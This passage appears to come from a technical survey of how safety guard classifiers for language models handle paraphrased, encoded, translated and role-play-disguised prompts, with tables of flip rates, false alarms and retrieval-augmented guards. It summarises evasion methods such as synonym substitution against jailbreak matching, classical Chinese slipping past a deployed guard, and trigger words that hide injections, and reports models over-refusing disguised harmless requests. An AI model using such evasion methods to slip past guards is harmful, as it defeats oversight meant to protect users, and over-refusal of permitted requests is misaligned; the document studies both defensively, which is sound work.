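Consistency losses don't always make a classifier more consistent. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added one to a small model that sorts requests by intent, using word swaps, deletions and repetitions to make the altered copies. Consistency fell from 89.4% to 89.0% on one dataset and from 66.5% to 58.8% on another, where the model was right only about 22% of the time. The paper attributes this to noise from the altered copies, since the model's ordinary training already grouped similar requests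 together.

### Results for six guards

Pinneri and Louizos used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the table, the average flip rate is the unweighted average of the three bins. The last two columns instead divide the original answers at the 0.5 threshold.

| Guard | Average flip rate | BeaverTails accuracy | Flips, originals flagged | Flips, originals passed |
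|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
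| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

Averaged over the six guards, the average flip rate fell by more than half after training, and accuracy rose for five of them. (For the three larger guards, the published averages after training don't match those calculated from the published bins, which are 27.8%, 5.3% and 16.0%.) The ShieldGemma guards were still wrong on more than half of the BeaverTails answers, so their consistency is of little use there.

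The average flip rate can also fall without any change in the verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant. This never changes a logit's sign, so every verdict at the 0.5 threshold stays the same. Yet with a constant of 5, it cut ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1%. Dividing by 5 turns a score of 0.98 into 0.69, so answers whose verdicts never flip moved from the confidently safe bin into the ambiguous one and lowered the rate there.

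The last two columns avoid this problem, and they show smaller and less uniform gains. Flips became less common among flagged answers, but for five of the six guards they became more common among passed answers. Training can still move answers from one group to the other, and the published percentages suggest that it often did. Llama Guard 3 1B's flip rate among flagged answers fell from 79.49% to 36.78%, and the smallest counts that match these percentages are 31 of 39 and 32 of 87. The smallest matching counts are 29 of 43 and 37 of 79 for Granite Guardian 2B, and 47 of 59 and 66 of 101 for the 8B version. If these are the real counts, these three guards flagged around twice as many original answers after training, and the number of flagged answers with a flip didn't fall. In that case, the rate fell because the guards flagged more answers together with all their paraphrases.

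Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gains in accuracy show a change in what the guards had learned, since rescaling the scores can't change accuracy, but a stricter threshold can. In one of their examples, training lowered Llama Guard 3 8B's score for a sentence disparaging women in computer science from 0.94 to 0.44, and its score for a slang version from 0.90 to 0.40. The guard had already been consistent about this pair before training. Comparing the guards before and after training at the same false-positive rate would separate a change in what they had learned from the effect of a stricter threshold.

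Training also changed how closely the guards' confidence matched their accuracy. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the two, fell from 0.26 to 0.18 for Llama Guard 3 8B but rose from 0.09 to 0.13 for Granite Guardian 8B.

### Pirate talk and legalese

Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the guards had only learned to handle Qwen's usual way of paraphrasing by having answers rewritten in four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. They conclude that the robustness gains generalise, but the flip rates only partly support this.

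| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58% → 37% | 84% → 75% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20% → 17% | 69% → 72% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42% → 18% | 84% → 56% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 85% → 27% | 91% → 82% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27% → 17% | 88% → 78% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% → 25% | 91% → 56% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

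Flips among confidently unsafe answers became less common for all six guards, so changing the style of such an answer was less likely to get it past a guard. Among confidently safe answers, flips became more common for both Llama Guard models and one Granite model, and less common for both ShieldGemma models and the other Granite model.

The confidently safe bin matters more than a plain average suggests, because it is probably much larger than the others. In the earlier test with ordinary paraphrases, Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate in this bin was 0.06% before training, which requires at least about 1,500 answers. The confidently unsafe bins seem tiny by comparison. In the style test, the model's flip rate there fell from 20% to 16.67%, which could mean one flip among five answers before training and one among six afterwards.

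Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are confidently safe, 30 confidently unsafe and 20 ambiguous. With Llama Guard 3 8B's rates, the average flip rate over the three bins falls from 49.7% to 40.6%, but the number of answers with a flip rises from about 96 to 121. Many of the extra flips would be harmless answers that the guard blocks only because of their style, a problem the next section examines. Some could be harmful answers that the guard had wrongly passed in their original wording, and the flip rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

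Pinneri and Louizos also acknowledge that the training and test paraphrases may share quirks of the model that generated them, and recommend testing on variants written by people.

### Rewording the prompt instead

Several studies from 2026 reworded prompts, though mostly to test models other than guards. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five chat models 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in their original form but a harmful one in at least one other form. Repeating the original wording five times produced no such change in either of the two models they checked. Of 250 harmless prompts, 6% to 18% were answered in their original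 form but refused in another. No single form was the most dangerous for every model.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They reworded the user's request in six ways in English and kept everything else the same, including the action. They also included a placebo that changed only the spacing, which alone changed 12.7% of one guard's verdicts. Rewording changed verdicts more often than the placebo by at most 1.4 percentage points for general-purpose models and 3.5 points for guards built for the task. Translation had a larger effect, reaching 10.5 points above the placebo for one guard reading Swahili.

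These guards look much steadier than the ones Pinneri and Louizos tested, but their input also includes the agent's action, while a prompt guard's input is only the user's request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether, the most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts.

The evidence on prompt guards themselves is patchier. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that first compares a prompt with known jailbreaks. A program replaced words with synonyms in each of 1,440 jailbreak prompts until the prompt no longer resembled the known ones or the program had made 20 attempts. Of the altered prompts, 3.3% got past both the comparison and a second check, whereas 6.9% of the unaltered prompts had got past the second check. The substitutions may have removed cues that made the jailbreaks work. The program searched only for ways around the first check,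 so a search against both might have got more prompts through.

Guards have more trouble with larger changes of style. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) tested five detectors on paraphrases tailored to each one, and three of them failed to detect the harmful prompts in one dataset. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that a guard Sangfor deployed in March 2026 missed harmful prompts written in classical Chinese, even though it was trained on about 200,000 records in two languages. None of these tests shows whether paraphrase-consistency training would have helped.

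### Restoring the text before classification

A developer can also leave the guard as it is and try to turn the altered text back into something it recognizes. This is easiest when the alteration follows a known rule. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, put a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3 8B:

1. Try to decode the prompt as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.
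2. If that fails, check whether the prompt is in Zulu, and if so translate it into English.
3. Otherwise try the 25 possible shifts of a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance away in the alphabet, until a language detector recognizes English.
4. Give the result to the guard.

The researchers also fine-tuned the guard with LoRA on 940 disguised harmful prompts. For the whole experiment, they applied ten attacks, including the three that the decoder handles, to each of 1,879 harmful requests.

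| System | Disguised harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.7% |
| With decoder | 76.2% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.3% |
| With both | 94.1% |

The decoder needs no training and adds about 38 milliseconds to the guard's 333 milliseconds. The full system raised recall from 2.6% to 98.7% on Base64 prompts, from 4.8% to 84.9% on Caesar ciphers, and from 32.7% to 76.3% on Zulu. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) found a similar effect for Base64 in a different guard, which caught 7% of encoded harmful prompts without decoding and all of them with it.

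After fine-tuning, however, the decoder added less than two percentage points. The fine-tuned guard missed only 7.7% of all disguised prompts, and 30% of the disguised prompts came from the three encoded or translated attacks. It must therefore have caught at least 74% of the encoded or translated prompts without the decoder, compared with about 13% before fine-tuning. It may have learned to interpret them, or to treat any strange string as harmful, because every fine-tuning example was harmful.

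The test can't distinguish these explanations, because its harmless prompts were ordinary, undisguised instructions. Yang and colleagues report false alarms only as part of a combined score, but the formula implies that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.1% to 1.1%. A developer would need to know how many harmless Base64 strings or Zulu questions the system blocks. The training and test prompts also used the same ten attacks, so the results are little evidence of how the system would handle a new one. The decoder can't help with a cipher its developers didn't anticipate.

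An earlier system, ATINTER, learned to restore altered text instead of following fixed rules. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), Gupta, Blum and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews with TextFooler, which replaces words one at a time until the verdict changes. Without changing the classifier, they then trained a T5 text generator to recover the original from every intermediate version and to leave unaltered text alone.

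The rewriter ATINTER cut the success rate of TextFooler attacks from 95.2% to 76.0%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 92.4% to 92.0%. Adversarial training of the classifier did worse on both measures, with attacks succeeding 94.3% of the time and accuracy falling to 88.4%. A larger rewriter gave more protection. About three quarters of attacks still succeeded against the standard version, but the attacker could query the system without limit.

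The same rewriter gave some protection to classifiers that were not used in its training. On news articles, it reduced TextFooler's success rate from 81.8% to 69.2%, compared with 27.0% for a rewriter trained on news. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the rate fell only from 98.9% to 97.2%. ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for one of the retrained classifiers. Gupta and colleagues did not test it on toxic or harmful text, and they advise developers to do so before using it on such text.

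Like erase-and-check, both systems can only undo tampering with an original text, so they have nothing to restore when a pupil words the request for the essay differently. A rewriter could still make such a request plainer, but it would first have to identify what the pupil is asking for, which is the guard's task.

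## What does perturbed training cost in false alarms?

A guard like Yang and colleagues', trained only on disguised harmful prompts, may learn to treat the disguise itself as harmful. If every role play and invented scenario in the training data hides a harmful request, the disguise predicts the label perfectly and may be easier to detect than the request. A guard that relies on the disguise catches more attacks but also blocks people who are writing fiction, playing a game or asking how to secure a computer.

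### How a disguise becomes a warning sign

Suppose the school's homework guard adds two numbers and flags any prompt whose total is above zero. A request for a finished essay counts as +2, and any other request counts as −2. Role play counts as +5, because every role-play prompt in the training data asked for an essay.

| Prompt | Request | Role play | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write my essay on Macbeth." | +2 | 0 | 2 | Flagged |
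| "You are Banquo's ghost. Write my essay on Macbeth." | +2 | +5 | 7 | Flagged |
| "Quiz me on Macbeth." | −2 | 0 | −2 | Passed |
| "You are Banquo's ghost. Quiz me on Macbeth." | −2 | +5 | 3 | Flagged by mistake |

The training data had no prompts like the last one, so the mistake never raised the loss. If the developer adds some and labels them harmless, each has a cross-entropy of $\ln(1+e^3)$, or 3.05, compared with 0.13 for the plain essay request. Training then reduces the weight on role play. DARWIN-Guard's disguised harmless prompts serve this purpose.

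*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same problem in chat models, which refuse harmless requests that come with role play, hypothetical framings or an assigned persona. An 8-billion-parameter model refused such requests 17.5% of the time. To make training examples, the researchers sampled four answers to each prompt and kept one that was not a refusal. For 9% of the prompts, all four answers were refusals, so those prompts were dropped. If refusals were independent, this would have happened for only about 0.1% of prompts, so the model must have refused certain prompts repeatedly. The dropped prompts were probably the ones the model most needed to train on.

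### Training with and without harmless counterparts

The clearest comparison comes from a chat model, Llama 2 7B, in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). The paper introduced WildJailbreak, a collection with plain and disguised versions of both harmful and harmless requests. The researchers fine-tuned the model on general instructions plus different parts of this collection. They then measured how often each resulting model refused 250 disguised harmless requests and the harmless questions in XSTest, and how often disguised harmful requests succeeded.

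| Safety examples in training | Disguised harmless requests refused | XSTest questions refused | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 8.4% | 71.0% |
| Plain harmful | 2.0% | 10.4% | 58.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 54.8% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 2.8% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| All four kinds | 1.6% | 8.8% | 1.7% |

Training on disguised harmful requests alone made the model refuse more than half of the disguised harmless ones. Adding harmless counterparts nearly eliminated the problem, while the success rate of attacks rose by only 1.5 percentage points. XSTest barely registered the difference. Its questions contain alarming words, as in "How do I kill a Python process?", but they are not disguised as jailbreaks. A developer who checked only XSTest would have chosen the model trained without harmless disguises, since it stopped slightly more attacks.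 (The disguised test requests came from the same generator as the training examples, so the counterparts might help less with unfamiliar styles.)

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) ran a similar comparison on a small encoder guard that looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to override those of the application that reads it. They first trained the guard on about 76,000 examples from public datasets, then added 435 injections in 17 formats that attackers use but that were underrepresented in the data, such as emails and spreadsheet files. They also introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words common in injections, such as "ignore".

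To reduce false alarms, researchers gave the guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged tokens, then retrained the guard from scratch.

| Training data | False positives, NotInject | False positives, other harmless prompts | Attacks caught |
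|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With injections in new formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With generated harmless prompts | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
| With both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The new injections raised recall but also made the guard flag more of the NotInject prompts. False positives fell on other harmless prompts, so the usual check would have missed this increase. Combining the two additions gave the highest recall and reduced both false-positive rates compared with the original guard. Lowering the threshold can't do this, because it never reduces false positives.

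The NotInject result probably overstates the improvement, since Li and Liu generated the harmless training prompts in much the same way as the test, with the same language model and the same combinations of one to three words. The improvement on other harmless prompts is better evidence. Retraining from scratch also mattered, because the existing guard still flagged 31.9% of NotInject when Li and Liu only fine-tuned it on the harmless prompts.

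Harmless training examples seem to reduce unnecessary refusals most when they resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identified features in a chat model's harmful training data that trigger refusals, and built 248 harmless examples around them. Training on these examples reduced unnecessary refusals more than training on about 22,000 general instructions did. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), adding 200 XSTest examples to a chat model's training data cut refusals on the rest of XSTest from 64% to 18%, with a small loss of safety.

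In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) report training their classifier, also called WildGuard, on nearly equal numbers of disguised harmful prompts (15,778) and disguised harmless ones (15,750). They placed several guards around a chat model and tested them on WildJailbreak. With WildGuard, 2.4% of disguised attacks succeeded and the model refused 0.4% of disguised harmless requests. With Aegis-Guard-Defensive, the figures were 12.4% and 16.0%. But Rao and colleagues made WildGuard's disguised prompts with the same method that produced the test, and they did not train a version that left out only the disguised harmless prompts. Their results therefore can't show how much the balance contributed.

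An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), trained classifiers to filter out text in which someone gets injured. Adversarial training did not change their false-positive rate much, but that rate was measured on data similar to the training data, where perturbed training did not hurt Li and Liu's guard either.

A guard can also learn the reverse, that some words signal harmlessness. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, found that a simple linear detector had learned such words. An attacker who knew the model could hide attacks by repeating "please", "creative" or "design".

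### False alarms on suspicious-looking prompts

False-positive rates on NotInject vary widely. In Li and Liu's tests, Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one, but it also caught only 28% of injections, because it is built to detect harmful requests. *Safety Reconstructed* also tested guards of this kind on NotInject. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.7%.

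Hashmi and colleagues sorted their detector's false alarms into categories. The largest were harmless technical instructions (30%), discussions of security or platforms (26%), words with more than one meaning (20%) and creative or role-play prompts (16%).

Questions on technical subjects can cause false alarms even without suspicious phrasing. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained to block weapons questions flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Among equally robust classifiers, larger ones generally had fewer false alarms on such questions.

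A classifier can score very well on familiar data and still have a high false-positive rate on other data. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small*, a 2026 encoder with about 140 million parameters, reached 99.2% accuracy on its own test split. NeuralTrust set its threshold to keep false positives at or below 1% on validation data, but the rate was 33.9% on NotInject and 83.4% on the harmless part of SPML, a collection of chatbot prompts. NeuralTrust keeps the training data private and doesn't say in the model card whether they included perturbed prompts. These results are therefore evidence that false positives can rise when the dataset changes, but they can't be used to judge the effect of perturbed training.

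The guard's F1 on SPML was nevertheless 87.2%. The published figures imply that about 78% of SPML's prompts are attacks, so a guard that flagged every prompt would have scored about 88%.

Some measured false alarms are labelling errors. Zaratiana and colleagues found that some prompts their guard flagged had contestable "safe" labels. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls among supposedly harmless records.

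The choice of prompts can also lower the false-positive rate. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers removed the harmless images that a guard for images and text had flagged, then reported false-positive rates of at most 0.4%.

### What an extra catch costs

Even a small rise in the false-positive rate matters when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a service receives one million queries, of which 1,000 are harmful, and perturbed training raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

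| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 4% |
| Harmful queries caught | 900 | 950 |
| False alarms | 29,970 | 39,960 |
| Share of flagged queries that are harmful | 2.9% | 2.3% |

The guard catches 50 more harmful queries and raises 9,990 more false alarms, about 200 for each extra catch. In general,

$$\frac{\text{extra false alarms}}{\text{extra catches}}=\frac{N_{\text{harmless}}}{N_{\text{harmful}}}\times\frac{\Delta\text{FPR}}{\Delta\text{recall}}$$

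where the $N$s count the queries and $\Delta$ is the change in each rate. Here, the first ratio is 999 and the second is 0.2. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same change would look like a bargain, with five extra catches for every extra false alarm. Whether 200 false alarms are too many depends on the harm. An operator might accept them to stop one request for a chemical weapon but not to stop one essay.

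Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that this is why prompt-injection detectors need extremely low false-positive rates. They compared recall with each detector's threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. Their own detector caught 65.3% of attacks, while Meta's Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. In Li and Liu's tests, Prompt Guard had caught 97.1% of attacks, more than any other system, but it also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless prompts. The two test sets differ, and Jacob and colleagues' detector had the advantage of being trained on data from their own benchmark. Still, most of Prompt Guard's high recall in Li and Liu's tests probably came from flagging most prompts, harmless or not.

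The same method can isolate the effect of perturbed training. In the example above, the developer would lower the original guard's threshold until it also flagged 4% of harmless prompts. If the original guard then caught 96% of the harmful ones, the training would have made the guard worse, even though recall rose from 90% to 95%. The comparison should include harmless prompts that look suspicious, because two guards can have the same false-positive rate on everyday questions and very different rates on role play.

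The comparison can also fix recall and measure false positives, but it depends just as much on the labels. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports false-positive rates at 95% recall on WildGuard's data, but it counts every disguised prompt as harmful, even when the underlying request is harmless. A guard that correctly passed a harmless role play would lose recall on this test, so a guard can score better by flagging such prompts, the mistake that harmless counterparts are meant to prevent.

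### When a new threshold is enough

If training raises the logit difference of every prompt by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount restores all the old verdicts. Recalibration can also help when a guard moves to a new service. NeuralTrust recommends choosing the threshold again on representative traffic. This needs few labels if harmful queries are rare, because the share of all traffic that the guard flags is then close to its false-positive rate. In the million-query example, the guard initially flags 3.09% of all queries and 3% of the harmless ones. An operator who wants a false-positive rate of about 1% could therefore set the threshold to flag 1% of recent traffic. The operator would still need labelled examples to measure how many harmful queries the guard misses at that threshold.

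Changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. In the Macbeth example, the harmless role play scores 3 and the plain request for an essay scores 2, so any threshold high enough to let the first through also lets the second through.

Hashmi and colleagues trained a linear detector on two collections of injections, and it flagged 65.2% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. In one test, they raised a detector's threshold until it flagged only about 5% of NotInject, but it then caught just 36.9% of the attacks in BIPIA, one of the two collections. When they instead added some NotInject prompts to the training data, the detector flagged 0.6% of the remaining ones. F1 on BIPIA fell from 0.770 to 0.730, but AUC stayed about the same (0.899 before, 0.904 after). The detector still ranked attacks above harmless texts about as well, so some of the fall in F1 may come from the choice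 of threshold.

They also compared two versions of a larger system that combines several detectors, both with thresholds chosen to keep false alarms on NotInject low. The version trained with NotInject examples flagged none of 113 held-out prompts and had an average F1 of 0.451 across the attack datasets. The version trained without them flagged six of the 113 and had an average F1 of 0.038. With only 113 prompts, zero flags is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.6%, or 26,000 false alarms in the million-query example.

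## What changes when the guard retrieves labelled examples?

An operator can reduce a guard's false alarms by changing its threshold or retraining it on more harmless prompts. If the guard is retrieval-augmented, the operator can also edit its knowledge base of labelled examples. The guard reads a few of these examples with each prompt, so adding one can change the verdict on similar prompts without retraining. But examples can also mislead the guard, and Guo and colleagues designed much of ADRAG's perturbed training to prevent this.

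### From query to verdict

The knowledge base is a list of queries, each with the label "safe" or "unsafe". Guo and colleagues use it in four steps:

1. Embed the query. An encoder converts it into a list of numbers. Earlier sections used embeddings of single words, but here one list represents the whole query.
2. Compare this list with the stored lists for the entries in the knowledge base.
3. Keep the $K$ most similar entries, leaving out any whose similarity is below a threshold.
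4. Join these entries and their labels to the query, and classify the combined text. If no entry passes the threshold, the guard reads the query alone.

A common measure for the second step is cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A search index avoids comparing the query with every entry, and retrieval adds only about 2 milliseconds in ADRAG.

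Retrieval can supply facts that the guard's weights lack. For example, if the knowledge base contains a safe-labelled request for the song "I Deserve to Bleed", the guard can identify the phrase as a title.

The same search can also find an entry with similar words and the opposite label. Guo and colleagues give the example of "I don't like the black color", which might retrieve a racist sentence that shares most of its words. For the school's homework guard, suppose a pupil writes "Rate my essay on Macbeth" and the search returns these entries:

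| Entry | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Write my essay on Macbeth." | Unsafe | 0.93 |
| "Mark my Macbeth summary out of ten." | Safe | 0.82 |
| "What grade would this essay get?" | Safe | 0.71 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the guard retrieves only the misleading entry, while at 0.6 it retrieves all three, two of which have the right label. A strict threshold removes loosely related entries, but the most misleading entry may also be the most similar.

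### When to follow a neighbour

Suppose the homework guard computes $r + wy$, where $r$ is its own score for the prompt and $y$ is the label of the nearest example (+1 for unsafe, −1 for safe). It flags the prompt if the total is above zero. "Rate my essay on Macbeth" has $r=-1$ and its nearest example is labelled unsafe, so the total is $w-1$. The guard correctly passes the prompt only if $w$ is at most 1.

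The school then bans forged sick notes and adds "Forge a sick note from my dad" to the knowledge base as unsafe. When a pupil asks "Write a sick note and sign it as my mother", the guard's own reading is again −1, because its training never covered forgery. The total is again $w-1$, but now the guard is right only if $w$ is above 1.

No fixed weight handles both prompts. The guard has to compare the two texts and determine whether they make the same kind of request. If it can, a single retrieved entry may be enough to introduce a new category of harm, which training on altered essay requests cannot do. But training a guard to resist misleading neighbours could also teach it to ignore useful entries like the one about sick notes.

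### New examples without retraining

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of update at Meta in *Class-RAG*, before ADRAG existed. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to read the two safe and two unsafe entries nearest to the prompt, each with a short explanation of its label. Since every prompt comes with two examples of each label, the guard can't decide by counting labels and has to compare the texts.

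The training data and the original library of 7,050 entries both came from CoPro, a collection of prompts from research on image generators. Chen and colleagues tested the guard on I2P++, which mixes unsafe image prompts with ordinary photo captions. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the guard's average precision across recall levels and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Fine-tuned Llama without retrieval scored 0.165, and Class-RAG with the CoPro library scored 0.229. Adding 1,691 entries to the library raised Class-RAG's score to 0.791 without retraining.

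The new entries came from held-out parts of I2P++ and a second test dataset, so I2P++ was no longer an unfamiliar source. The result shows that the guard can adapt quickly once someone has labelled examples from the new source, but it is little evidence of how the guard handles queries that nobody has labelled yet. Chen and colleagues also averaged the scores over the original prompts and eight altered versions, with changes like typing errors and split words. Adding 212 new entries raised this average from 0.235 to 0.501, and adding all 1,691 raised it to 0.677.

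Retrieving irrelevant examples may be worse than retrieving none. The average score on I2P++ was 0.303 with no reference examples and 0.235 with examples from CoPro alone. Retrieval also helped little with altered text when the prompts were unfamiliar. On CoPro's ordinary test set, Class-RAG averaged 0.938 over the original and altered versions, compared with 0.908 for Llama without retrieval. On CoPro's out-of-distribution test set, the scores were 0.920 and 0.915.

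Knowledge bases can also store attacks. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of known jailbreaks to infer the request behind a suspicious prompt and the strategy that disguises it. An operator can add a newly discovered strategy to the database without training a model. The authors report that the system made two strong attacks, PAP and PAIR, much less effective and rejected few harmless queries.

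Retraining can be fairly quick too. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected ten months of real conversations and found that detectors trained at one point did poorly on later jailbreaks. When they retrained their detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A knowledge base is still faster to change. Chen and colleagues say updates to theirs take effect within minutes to hours.

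### How ADRAG's teacher learns to use context

Guo and colleagues train a 395-million-parameter encoder, the teacher, and later distil it into a smaller student. They first teach it to use good examples. For each training query, they retrieve entries above a strict similarity threshold and minimise the usual cross-entropy, $L_{\text{train}}$. They then add perturbed examples, which they produce in four ways:

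- A language model with 22 billion parameters writes misleading variants of the retrieved entries. Some contradict the query's correct label.
- A different encoder or similarity measure, such as word overlap, retrieves a different set of entries.
- A looser similarity threshold lets in entries that are only partly related.
- Character edits and shuffled words add noise to both the query and its retrieved entries.

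They tuned the language model with reinforcement learning to fool the guard. The reward was zero if the guard classified a variant correctly. Otherwise it was one minus the probability the guard assigned to the correct label, so a confident mistake earned a higher reward than a narrow one. The tuning raised the attack's success rate by about 6% compared with prompting alone.

The full loss combines both sets of examples:

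$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{train}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the cross-entropy with perturbed examples and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose the teacher gives "Rate my essay on Macbeth" a 0.9 probability of being safe when its neighbours are helpful, but only 0.3 when they are misleading. The losses are 0.11 and 1.20. With $\lambda=1$, the misleading neighbours contribute over 90% of the total loss, so training mostly teaches the guard to discount them.

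Unlike a word swap, a misleading neighbour doesn't change the query, so the query's label normally stays correct. The exception is an entry that introduces a new rule. If the school has just banned forged sick notes, a neighbour labelled unsafe is correct even if it contradicts the guard's earlier training, and the guard should follow it. Guo and colleagues don't report testing whether the perturbed teacher still follows such entries.

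Guo and colleagues state the goal as a min-max objective, but $L_{\text{adv}}$ contains no maximum. They retrieve or generate all the perturbed contexts and attach them to the queries before they start optimising the teacher. Tuning the attack model did involve searching for the guard's mistakes, but they do not repeat that search as the teacher learns. Although the "A" in ADRAG stands for "adversarial", its training is therefore augmentation with a fixed set of perturbed contexts. A continuing search worked better for DARWIN-Guard, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether it would for ADRAG.

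### An ablation with three versions

To separate the effects of retrieval and perturbation, Guo and colleagues trained three versions of the 395-million-parameter model on WildJailbreak alone. The first used plain fine-tuning, the second added retrieval, and the third added perturbed examples as well as retrieval. The table gives their F1 scores. The last two columns show coverage, the share of queries for which at least one entry passed the similarity threshold.

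| Test data | Plain F1 | Retrieval F1 | Retrieval and perturbation F1 | Coverage, retrieval | Coverage, retrieval and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.54% | 98.87% |
| WildMix | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.868 | 13.83% | 97.00% |
| ToxicChat | 0.638 | 0.622 | 0.689 | 14.40% | 78.64% |
| ToxiGen | 0.395 | 0.407 | 0.451 | 49.68% | 99.67% |
| Prosocial | 0.570 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 19.84% | 99.55% |
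| Dynahate | 0.528 | 0.471 | 0.516 | 59.06% | 99.59% |
| Average, weighted by size | 0.557 | 0.563 | 0.600 | | |

Retrieval alone raised the average by 0.006, and the version with perturbed examples raised it by another 0.037. Several scores are very low, though. A coin toss would get a weighted F1 of about 0.5 or more with any mix of labels, and none of the three versions reached that on ToxiGen. Guo and colleagues do not report false-positive rates for this experiment, so the gains could come partly from flagging more or fewer prompts overall.

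### Why Dynahate's neighbours mislead

Retrieval lowered F1 on Dynahate, a hate-speech collection, by 0.057. Guo and colleagues found that, at a similarity threshold of 0.85, queries and their retrieved entries had different labels in 71% of pairs on Dynahate, 20% each on ToxiGen and Prosocial, 5% on WildMix and 1% on ToxicChat.

They attribute the 71% to annotation noise and label imbalance, but Dynahate's design explains it better. Trained annotators wrote its entries over four rounds while trying to fool a classifier (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020, *Learning from the Worst*). In the last three rounds, half of the entries are small edits of other entries, made to reverse the label. For example, an annotator might negate an attack on a group or redirect it at "the local council". About 15,000 of the 41,255 entries are such edits, so many texts have a near-copy with the opposite label.

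Label imbalance can't explain much, because 54% of the entries are hateful. Entries picked at random would have had a different label about half the time, so on Dynahate the closest neighbours predicted the label less well than random ones would have. Dynahate is a severe test of retrieval, and ordinary traffic probably contains far fewer pairs of similar texts with opposite labels.

The retrieval-only guard seems to have relied partly on these neighbours' labels. If it had copied the neighbour's label for the 59% of Dynahate queries that had one, and matched the plain guard on the rest, its score would have dropped to about 0.39, treating F1 as accuracy. Its actual score was 0.471. With perturbed examples, the guard recovered most of the loss but still did slightly worse than the plain guard, which uses no neighbours.

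### Two changes at once

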